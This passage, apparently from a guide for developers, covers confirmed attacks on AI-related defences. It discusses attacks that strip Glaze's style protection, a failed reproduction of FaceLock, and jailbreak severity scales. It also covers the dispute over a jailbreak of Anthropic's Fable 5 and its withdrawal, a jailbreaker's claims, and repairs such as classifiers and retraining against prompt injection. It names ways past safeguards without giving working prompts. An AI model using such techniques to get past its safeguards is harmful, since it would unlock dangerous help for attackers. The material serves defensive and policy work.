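The bottom row compares whichever of four forgeries the annotators liked best with a single forgery from unprotected art. That comparison would come out above 50 per cent even if Glaze did nothing. It is a fair picture of what a patient forger can achieve, but a poor measure of how much protection is left. The row for noisy upscaling is a better measure, and it stays some way below 50 per cent. Hönig and colleagues describe forgeries made with their best methods as indistinguishable, on average, from those made with unprotected art. For noisy upscaling alone, this slightly overstates the result on Glaze, though the difference is too small to reassure an artist much.

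Results also varied widely between artists. Noisy upscaling scored 56 per cent on quality for Edward Hopper but 12 per cent for one of the contemporary artists, whose style the model had trouble imitating even from unprotected pictures. A developer who repeated the test with that artist alone would conclude that Glaze works well. With only 50 judgements per artist, it is also hard to tell whether the difference between 40 per cent and 50 per cent for a single artist is due to chance.

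The top row of the table, which shows results without any circumvention, was arguably worse news for Glaze's makers than the attack. In the text of the paper, the researchers put the success rate without circumvention at 30 per cent, close to the figure for style, and contrast it with a rate of at most 10 per cent implied by Glaze's own evaluation. Glaze's makers never reported that 10 per cent. They asked people whether each imitation succeeded, and found that imitations of unprotected art failed in 4 per cent of cases and imitations of protected art succeeded in 6 per cent. A consistent judge would prefer the imitation of protected art only if it had succeeded or the imitation of unprotected art had failed, so this could happen in at most 6 + 4 = 10 per cent of cases.

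Hönig and colleagues think the gap probably comes from small differences in how the two teams trained the forger's model. Glaze's makers had sent them the original training script on request, and it used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the published description of Glaze named version 2.1. Hönig's team used a standard script from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that was not designed to defeat Glaze. This script also produced better forgeries from unprotected art. For one artist, the paper shows that Glaze held up against the original script but did much worse against the standard one.

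This explanation is plausible, but the two studies differed in more than the training script. They also asked different people different questions, and the user study did not repeat every comparison with the original script. The exact cause makes little practical difference to Glaze's users, since a forger can choose any script. Even the lower figure of 22.2 per cent for quality is more than twice the implied limit.

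The researchers could not match everything either, because Glaze's makers did not share the code of the tool itself. The study instead used version 1.1.1 of the public Windows application at its strongest settings. According to the Glaze website, the team keeps the code closed to make adaptive attacks harder. That is a legitimate reason, but without the code the researchers could not set Glaze's perturbation to the same strength as that of the other tools.

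### The Glaze team's response

Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the paper, says in *Why I attack* (2024) that the Glaze team received an early draft to check for errors.

The team replied in a note on the Glaze website, which began by thanking the researchers for their rigorous testing and for contacting the team first. The team had written its own implementation of noisy upscaling and tested it on two versions of the tool. These tests confirmed some of the paper's claims. The attack greatly weakened the protection in version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0, which was released after the researchers finished their user study.

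The team's main technical objection was that noisy upscaling often ruins the picture along with the protection. The model has to fill in many of the pixels after noise is added, and this replaces detail the artist painted. A forger who removes more of the protection therefore loses more of the style. The team reported the worst damage on faces, textured art and high-contrast work, while flat, smooth styles were more vulnerable to the attack. The objection was reasonable because a forgery without the artist's brushwork may not be worth much, and anyone with the attack code could test the claim.

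In the same note, the team announced Glaze 2.1, which made some short-term adjustments to version 2.0 and was due for release that day. The team said it could not guarantee that its implementation of the attack was identical to the researchers', but it had used that implementation to replicate the paper's results on samples from version 1.1.

The researchers later shared their code. The team added results from it to the note and acknowledged that it produced better-quality images than their own implementation. This weakens the objection about ruined pictures, because the team had first judged the damage using a copy that degraded images more than the original did. It is hard to say by how much, since the note shows sample pictures of three kinds and gives no success rates. The earlier check on version 1.1 had not revealed the difference. Samples can show that an attack works, but they are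 a poor way to tell whether a copy works as well as the original.

The team deserves credit for putting the correction at the top of its own note, where artists would see it. It still maintained that version 2.1 protects better than earlier versions and that the effect of the attack varies between artists. The note does not include the date the code arrived, so it is unclear whether the team could have used it before releasing the update. Waiting would also have left artists using version 2.0 for longer.

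In their 2025 paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Hönig and colleagues write that Glaze 2.1 explicitly targets the methods they studied, but warn that somebody could still adapt a new attack to it. The claim that version 2.1 gives stronger protection comes from the Glaze team's own tests. Neither the note nor the paper reports a user study of version 2.1 comparable to the one for version 1.1.1. Hönig and colleagues tested version 2.0 on the work of only one contemporary artist, who draws in a cartoon style, and found that noisy upscaling still gave almost perfect imitations.

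Later tests of version 2.1 do not fill this gap directly. Nasyrov, Bach and Laube (2025), in *Evaluating Glaze’s Effectiveness*, showed 90 people images in the style of four historical artists and asked them to select all those that best represented each style. Participants selected 26.5 per cent of the images from models trained on protected pictures. The quality and style figures that Hönig and colleagues reported for version 1.1.1 without circumvention also happen to average 26.5 per cent, but this does not show that the two versions protect equally well. Participants in the later study could select any number of images, and chose 57.4 per cent of those from unprotected art, so 50 per cent has no special meaning there. Nasyrov and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 1.5. When a model gave inconsistent results, they generated up to 25 images per prompt and showed participants the best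 three, which helps the forger.

The Glaze team and its critics had a second disagreement, which no reproduction could settle. In its note, the team took the paper's message to be that imperfect protection is worse than none. It replied that virus scanners and spam filters are also imperfect and still very useful, that artists suffer real harm every day, and that most of them understand they will have to update their protection. In the paper, the critics put their view a little more mildly. They warn that an unreliable tool may lead artists to release work they would otherwise have held back, and they urge people to develop other kinds of protection. Who is right depends largely on what artists would do without Glaze, which neither side measured.

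The argument also became personal. Ben Zhao, whose research group makes Glaze, posted messages about Carlini on a Discord server with 15,000 members, and Carlini answered them publicly on 24 June 2024. Three days later SPY Lab, the ETH Zurich group that hosts the attack code, published a post called "Glazing over security", suggesting in its summary that the actions of Glaze's makers may not be in their users' best interest. Reproducing an attack depends on small favours, such as sending a missing file or explaining an odd setting, and people are less likely to ask for them during a public quarrel.

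### The earlier reply to IMPRESS

The Glaze team had handled an earlier attack differently. In 2023 Bochuan Cao and colleagues developed IMPRESS, which tries to cancel Glaze's perturbation by adding another one. They shared their code with the Glaze team and discussed the attack with them before publishing. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran that code with the original settings for cleaning the pictures and raised four objections.

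The first objection was that Cao's team had concentrated on famous painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles the image generator had already learned. Most people who rely on Glaze are living artists whose work the generator has barely learned. When the Glaze team tried IMPRESS on pictures by two of them, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the forgeries had many visible artefacts. The second objection was that IMPRESS worked poorly on smooth painted surfaces, even with historical painters such as Ivan Aivazovsky. The third was that it blurred pictures and removed texture even when they were unprotected.

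The last objection was that Cao's team had used a score from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to check whether a forgery belonged to the same genre as the original. A very bad cubist painting is still cubist, so a forgery can score well without fooling anyone. The Glaze team had partly relied on CLIP scores in its own first evaluation, but stopped using them in October 2023 for this reason.

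The reply illustrates the failures with a handful of pictures and no counts, so it shows that IMPRESS can fail but not how often. The team also trained the forger's model with its own earlier setup, using Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it matched only the cleaning stage of the attack. It did show forgeries from unprotected art next to the others, which makes it less likely that poor training caused all the artefacts. The cleaning code came from the attackers, so the failures can't be blamed on a weak copy of that code. The objections were specific enough for other researchers to design a study around them.

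In 2024, Hönig and colleagues answered several objections to attacks on Glaze, most clearly the one about living artists. Noisy upscaling succeeded about as often for contemporary artists (43.5 per cent) as for historical ones (42.2 per cent). They also had Mechanical Turk users judge the results instead of relying on automatic scores, though the Glaze team had already argued that such users often lack the expertise to judge a forgery. The researchers replied that these people make up a large part of the audience for digital art, so an artist can lose business to a forgery that convinces them. They added that a small number of artists also found the attacks effective, which supports their case, but a larger test with professional artists would be more persuasive.

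The study tested the objection about damaged pictures indirectly. The annotators compared each forgery with one made from unprotected art, so any blurring counted against the attack. Noisy upscaling still reached 39.4 per cent for quality on Glaze. The question about smooth surfaces remains partly open, because the study included varied styles but did not report smooth ones as a group. Smooth styles had been difficult for IMPRESS, but the Glaze team later found them more vulnerable to noisy upscaling. The safest style therefore depends on the attack, and a test set chosen for one attack may be misleading for the next.

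These answers apply to noisy upscaling and do not vindicate IMPRESS. The researchers conclude that the main idea of IMPRESS is sound, and their extended version improved the quality of forgeries. But it scored 27.8 per cent on style against Glaze, slightly less than the 30.8 per cent that a forger achieved without trying to counter Glaze at all. The Glaze team was probably right to doubt IMPRESS, but Glaze's users were no safer, because a simpler attack worked better.

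### When the defence's own results do not reproduce

A developer may also find that the defence never performed as its makers reported. FaceLock is a tool for protecting photographs of people from malicious AI editing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *Edit Away and My Face Will not Stay* that earlier tools tried to block edits, which worked unreliably because people can ask for so many different ones. FaceLock instead adds a perturbation to the photograph beforehand, so that the edit goes ahead but the result no longer shows the person's recognisable features.

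In Zerkowski's *Revisiting "Edit Away and My Face Will Not Stay"* (2026), five researchers tried to reproduce FaceLock's published results. They ran the code that FaceLock's developers had released, compared it step by step with the method in the original paper, and recorded ambiguities that made the results hard to reproduce. They could not reproduce the performance trends the paper reported, and their output was generally worse. When they tested a wider range of photographs and editing requests, and a harder set of faces, some pictures came out well, but only a small fraction matched the quality in the original paper.

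The first results may still be correct despite the failure, because the released code may differ from the code that produced them, or an unreported setting may matter a great deal. Either problem also affects anyone who later attacks the tool. If a researcher downloads FaceLock and breaks it, the attack may succeed partly because the public code gives weaker protection than the makers' own copy. The makers could object that the researcher never tested the real FaceLock, but that would do little to help other people, who can use only the public code.

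Zerkowski also criticises using prompt fidelity, or how closely the edited picture follows the editor's request, as a main measure of success. For a tool that lets the edit happen, the most important question is whether anyone can still recognise the person, and prompt fidelity doesn't measure that. Zerkowski argues for openly weighing identity protection against how much of the original image survives. A tool could score well on protection by wrecking the photograph, but few people would want to post the result.

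### The order of checks

The developer should first ask the researchers for their code, settings and test material, and for the exact version of the defence they attacked. If a dangerous flaw needs a quick repair, the developer can start straight away, but it should not announce that the attack fails before testing the original method.

The first run uses the researchers' setup with no defence. For Glaze, this means training on unprotected pictures. For a chatbot filter, it means putting the test questions to the model in a secure setting with the filter switched off. If the forgeries are poor or the answers useless even without the defence, something is wrong with the setup, and a later failed attack would not show whether the defence works.

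Next, the developer adds the defence but leaves out the attack. A run like this exposed Glaze's dependence on a particular training script. It also shows whether the developer can still reproduce its own published results, which FaceLock's makers would want to know before disputing an attack.

The third step is to run the attack on the version that the researchers broke, using their measure of success. The result does not have to match the reported figure exactly. If the researchers found a success rate of 40 per cent from 50 judgements and the developer finds 30 per cent from another 50, chance could easily explain the gap. A drop from 40 per cent to 5 per cent more likely means that the developer's copy differs from the original, which is a reason to go back to the researchers.

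The developer should start changing things only then, and one at a time. It can run the original attack on the newest version of the defence, then try other artists or questions, and then look for a better measure. Objections about realism belong at this stage, and they can be good, as the reply to IMPRESS shows. If a developer tests a new version of the defence with its own copy of the attack and the attack fails, either the new version or the copy could be the reason. The Glaze team tried to guard against this by testing its copy on version 1.1 first, but comparing success rates would have been a stronger check than comparing samples.

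If the code is not available, or a company's lawyers will not let its engineers run it, the developer has to write its own version and should send some of the output to the researchers to check. Any statement in the meantime should say that the test used the developer's own implementation, as the Glaze team's note did.

A developer who wants to keep a tool's code closed could help researchers by offering to process their test pictures at agreed settings. This would have let Hönig and colleagues compare the three tools more evenly without seeing how Glaze works.

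The researchers should give the developer the code that produced their results, ideally with the first report. If publishing the code would put people at risk, as with a jailbreak that unlocks help with weapons, they can share it privately. They should also list all their settings, including any mistakes. Hönig and colleagues disclose that they entered one value wrongly and saw no difference in the results, which could save someone else days of confusion. They also offer their test images to other researchers on request and show randomly chosen cases in which the attack did badly. Someone on the research team has to stay available while the developer runs its tests, because a draft sent for error-checking, like the one the Glaze team received, is useful only if the developer can get answers to its questions.

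## Judging how serious a confirmed attack is

An attack can work as reported and still do little harm. A jailbreak may only get a chatbot to explain something textbooks already cover, and a developer who treats it as an emergency takes engineers away from worse problems. The usual repair, a stricter filter, also turns away some legitimate users. If the developer underrates an attack, attackers have longer to use it, and other companies or government agencies have less time to prepare.

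Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classifies jailbreaks as minor, narrow harmful or universal. As a safety margin, Anthropic's filters deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within this margin or ambiguous ones just beyond it. These categories are too coarse to rank a narrow jailbreak that unlocks something very dangerous against a broad one that unlocks very little. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of a more detailed scale.

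### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. Anthropic drafted it with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to its strongest models for defensive security work. The levels run from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times more serious than the one below. The grader scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

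| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many hacking tasks the same technique works on | One vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success within a try or two |
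| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public |

The grader scores capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise the grader adds up the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. The developer may raise that level but not lower it. Reasons for raising it include an unusually dangerous single output, a weakness that will take a long time to repair, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with another unrepaired one.

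Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in using language models. A technique that only a skilled jailbreaker can operate may still produce output that would help a professional hacker. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the answers that work. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, in its examples, Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials as CJS-0.

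One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component that a huge number of Java programs use. It became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a secret way into much of the world's software, so the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the gain is zero because every vulnerability scanner already detects it. The calculation stops there and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model's output is the same in both cases.

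The 2021 case also shows why developers need to use judgement when applying the scale. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, which lowers the total. But Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise a grade, so the developer could still treat the case as critical.

A jailbreak's grade is valid only for the date it was given. The developer should record which tools and models it used for comparison, and grade the jailbreak again if the technique leaks. Regrading is especially important for discoverability, because the score is lower while the finder keeps the technique confidential and rises as soon as somebody posts it online.

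### Problems with a single score

When capability gain is measured against other companies' models, a jailbreak of any one model scores low if several companies have released models that can do the same dangerous thing, even though the overall danger has grown. Anthropic reasonably answers that blocking a task on one model does little when attackers can use another, and deprives defenders of a useful tool. That answer suits a company deciding how urgently to repair its own filter, but it is less helpful to a government, which could act on all the models at once.

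0DIN, a bug bounty for AI models, counts this differently. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a scoring method in which a technique that breaks ten models is more severe than one that breaks only one. Both approaches make sense, because more developers have to act when a technique breaks many models, even if it adds little to what attackers can already do.

Adding the four scores also lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another. A modest capability gain with high scores for ease and discoverability can reach the same total as a large gain with low scores for both. A developer might want to respond to those two cases quite differently, so it should keep the four scores alongside the total.

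The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity score in software security, became the main guide to which flaws organisations should repair first, although it does not account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected computer does. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) cites research finding that relying on CVSS severity alone was no better than picking flaws at random. CISA has since dropped CVSS as the basis for US government repair deadlines. According to the newsletter, jailbreak scores will probably need to reflect context too, because the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

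*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes four criteria that cover some of this context. Three are how universal the jailbreak is, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, over a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task by itself. Anthropic's draft has no separate criterion for depth.

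The CJS scale does not apply to image tools such as Glaze, but its questions suit them fairly well. In the 2024 study, noisy upscaling gave forgers a substantial gain against Glaze, though some protection remained. The technique worked on many artists and the code is public, so breadth and discoverability would score high. The Glaze team also had no way to repair pictures already in circulation, which would be a reason to raise the grade under Anthropic's list.

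### What the grade should change

A severity grade is useful only if it changes what the developer does. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. A developer should surely move just as fast when the damage has not yet started, but Anthropic's post gives no timetable for the lower levels.

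CNAS lists possible responses in rising order of severity: patching the particular jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more generally, restricting access to users with verified identities, and withdrawing the model from the public. It also suggests protecting the likely targets. If a jailbreak enables attacks on a certain kind of system, the government can help operators strengthen those systems while the developer works on the filter. They can do this only if someone warns them, so the grade should also determine whom the developer tells.

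A workable rule would be for developers to record a CJS-0 report and explain the decision to the finder, fix low- and medium-severity jailbreaks on a normal schedule, and start fixing anything more severe the same day while warning other affected developers and the government. Anthropic has promised to notify government agencies of "significant" jailbreaks but hasn't defined the term. It would do better to tie the promise to a level on its scale.

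### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic drafted the scale after a dispute over severity had taken two of its models off the market. It had released the two, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for general use, and Anthropic had given its filters a larger safety margin than those of any earlier model.

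According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AISI and others had together tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch and had not found a universal jailbreak, though they had found weaknesses. CNAS notes that Anthropic's documentation for the model described a jailbreak that AISI had developed within hours for single exchanges and extended to longer tasks within days.

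Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told the company, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, as Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

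On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 that afternoon the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls, which barred foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model without a government licence. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone that night.

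Two and a half weeks of negotiation followed. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of approved organisations, citing "significant progress" in talks with the company, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June after an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

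Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Anthropic argued from the start that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. On 12 June, it described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had reviewed as few, minor and previously known, and reported that other public models could find them without any bypass. On 30 June, it said that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It also said that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and that every model it tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

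The administration considered the jailbreak serious because of the model behind the filter. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on 13 June that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises Sacks's argument that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. Officials went further in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying the workaround had opened the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

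The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. According to Sacks, officials asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company. Anthropic's side says that officials set the 90-minute deadline in a call at 1 p.m. and gave no details of the threat. A source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue. Most of these claims come from unnamed people with a stake in the outcome, and nobody has released a record of the calls. Both accounts could be partly true. If Anthropic spent the short time it had arguing that the flaw was minor, officials may well have taken that as a refusal to fix it.

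Anthropic published more technical evidence than the government did, though not enough for outsiders to repeat its tests. It also showed Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that the researchers had obtained ordinary defensive help and had needed several manual steps to use it. Anthropic had chosen her, and she appeared at that point to be the only outside expert who had read the paper.

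Anthropic's account also changed in one respect, because its first statement did not mention the exploit code. Anthropic described what the technique unlocked as "routine defensive cybersecurity work", which seems generous because the categories it published in July count developing exploits as high-risk activity that Fable 5 should block. The capability gain could still be zero if Haiku 4.5 can write the same code, but the filter had let through something it was supposed to stop.

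The government published no technical evidence, and the letter became public only when Bloomberg obtained it. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which uses the models made possible. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that assessment was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic reports that CAISI has tested both the old and new safeguards and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI's view is evidence against the charge of recklessness,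 although strong safeguards can still have one dangerous gap.

The most important technical question is what else the technique could have unlocked. Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could have produced the outputs in Amazon's report, but not what would have happened if someone had used the technique to look for flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique unlocked none of the abilities specific to such a model, while officials say it unlocked all of them. Neither side published a test on harder targets, which would have been the best way to settle the matter.

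The CJS scale would not have resolved this disagreement. By Anthropic's account, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, while by the administration's account it scores high on both capability gain and breadth. A shared scale could still have helped by pointing both sides to the same missing test. Anthropic's case is better supported because it named models that others could try, but the evidence covers only the outputs in the report.

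The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order. Anthropic had already clashed with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Herrera and Nolan cite reporting that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic had widened foreign access to Mythos. Officials also reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. AI Village, which runs public contests in breaking AI models, objects in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that no developer could meet such a standard. There would also be no point in grading how serious a bypass is if every bypass justified a withdrawal.

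A developer in a similar dispute should give the government a written severity grade and the tests that support it, and offer a temporary restriction while both sides check the result. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to repair the flaw or pause access. That may be hindsight, but restricting one function for a few days would have been far less disruptive than losing both models for more than two weeks.

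### The jailbreak claimed on social media

Anthropic was also disputing a separate claim about Fable 5. Shortly after the launch, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, announced on X that several coordinated prompting methods had "liberated" the model. The posts included screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied Pliny had jailbroken its safety systems. The company said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but that the separate classifiers guarding against the worst uses were still working. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general public information. Anthropic had reviewed recent usage too, and said it found no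 sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous material.

Fable 5 automatically hands some sensitive requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so a user could easily mistake one model's answer for the other's. An outside chemist or security specialist could use the screenshots to check the objection that the information was already public. But only Anthropic could see which model had produced each answer or search other customers' usage, so readers had to trust the company on both points. Anthropic's definition of a jailbreak also excluded a failure that many people would call one.

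### Who should do the grading

Developers have an obvious reason to judge their own failures leniently. When Anthropic called Amazon's finding minor, it had recently filed to go public and its newest product was at stake. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak damages their reputation. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models before release for many developers. In its experience, they listen to reports but dispute the severity, set their own dates for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act.

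This shows a conflict of interest, but not how often it leads to a wrong grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't count the reports that developers graded too low. Finders have the opposite incentive, since a higher grade can bring them a larger reward and more recognition. Inconsistency between companies is easier to show. Each company applies its own criteria, often unpublished, so one may consider a flaw grave while another considers it minor.

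The simplest remedy is to publish the criteria in enough detail for a specialist in the field to predict the grade. Anthropic's CJS scale partly does this for hacking. Biological jailbreaks need their own scale because they have to be compared with published science and laboratory skill, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest drawing on existing standards such as BioTIER. With a published scale, a developer could still choose a convenient score for each criterion, but it would have to state that score, and the finder could then dispute it.

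Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also let finders appeal to an independent expert, who would apply the same published criteria. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include each case in its published statistics. A developer that often overruled experts would have to explain why. This seems a good compromise for most jailbreaks, because the developer can still act immediately on its own grade during the appeal. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their proposed clearinghouse to do the grading.

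Somebody also has to maintain the scale. Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which sell AI models that others will attack. The newsletter Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors keeping their own vulnerability scores, and suggests moving the work to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance. OWASP already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's writer helped found that project, as did people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so the companies would still have some influence, but no single company would control it.

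The best argument for leaving grading to developers is that they have much of the necessary information. They know what the model can do without its safeguards, which filters were running, and whether other customers have tried the same technique. The dispute with Pliny depended partly on records that only the developer could see. An outside grader without this information might mistake an answer from a weaker model for a failure of the stronger one, or not realise that criminals were already using a jailbreak.

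However, this argument supports making developers supply evidence, not giving them the final word. Anyone with an account can test whether GPT-5.5 finds the same flaw, and anyone can search for a technique online. Where the developer's records or unprotected model are needed, a grader could inspect logs and test the model under a confidentiality agreement, much as the panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed would examine a developer's private data. Anthropic has already promised government testers early access to its models and their safeguards, so it evidently considers such access possible.

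CNAS would give much of the work to two government agencies, CAISI and the NSA. They would run a permanent process that receives new jailbreaks, reproduces them and their variants, tests them on models from across the industry, and assesses them on CNAS's four criteria. They would also meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. With a process like this, officials in June could have known within days whether Amazon's technique unlocked more than other models already offered. CNAS acknowledges that the process would only inform the government's decision.

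Developers may hesitate to take part if an early report can lead to a ban. After the June order, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government (Ma, 2026, *'It's not a jailbreak'*). CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued that order. CAISI's graders would need enough independence to publish a low grade when the department's leaders want a high one. Developers would also need some assurance that officials will wait for the grade before acting, except when an attack is already under way.

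## Repairing the defence and testing the repair

A developer can often write a rule within hours that blocks the exact prompts the researchers used. An attacker may then get past the rule by changing a few words. A lasting repair takes more thought about what to change, and the developer can find out whether it worked only by having people attack the defence again.

### Five kinds of repair

The options differ a good deal in speed and cost. These are rough timings for a service that the developer hosts:

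| Repair | How soon it can reach users | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting faulty code or settings | Hours or days | Usually little |
| Adding or strengthening a filter | Days or weeks | Refusals of harmless requests, more computing |
| Retraining the model | Weeks or months | Training costs, side effects on other answers |
| Changing an interface | As soon as the developer switches it over | Features that honest customers use |
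| Withdrawing the defence | Immediately | Whatever protection it still gave |

With a tool that people install, such as Glaze, the developer also has to wait for them to update it.

Faulty code is the easiest kind of flaw to repair because developers can identify the mistake. In 2025 the UK's AISI found settings in OpenAI's products that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company corrected them. Such corrections rarely affect honest users.

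Most jailbreaks don't depend on a mistake of this kind, so the developer of a chatbot usually turns to the filter. This can increase both refusals of harmless requests and the computing needed. In an early prototype of Anthropic's filter, both were too high to be practical, as the company's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges. A revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. It needed 23.7 per cent more computing than the model alone and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the next version, reports that the extra computing and refusals limited where the company could use the filter.

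The newer system works in two stages. A probe that needs little computing monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, which examines the question and answer together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1 per cent extra computing and a 0.05 per cent refusal rate for harmless requests. That is about 500 refusals per million harmless requests, down from 3,800. The newer system is also stronger and needs less computing than the old one, but it took about a year of research. Fable 5's new classifier, which Anthropic built in under three weeks, followed the more usual pattern of blocking the reported technique but causing more false alarms.

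Developers can also retrain the model itself, as OpenAI did in December 2025 for the agent in its Atlas browser, which clicks and types on the user's behalf. An automated attacker built by OpenAI had found a new class of prompt injections, so the company trained a new version of the model to ignore them and gave it to all Atlas users. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI nevertheless compares prompt injection to online scams and, like the NCSC, doubts that anyone will ever fully solve it.

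Few developers can retrain a large model whenever a report arrives. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) note that major updates are costly and infrequent, so models remain in use with known gaps. They propose a small trained prefix that the developer attaches to every input to make the model behave more like a safer one. The prefix adds only 0.003 per cent more parameters to LLaMA-2, and they report safety gains comparable to those of better-trained models. A developer would still have to test such a patch against attackers who know it is there.

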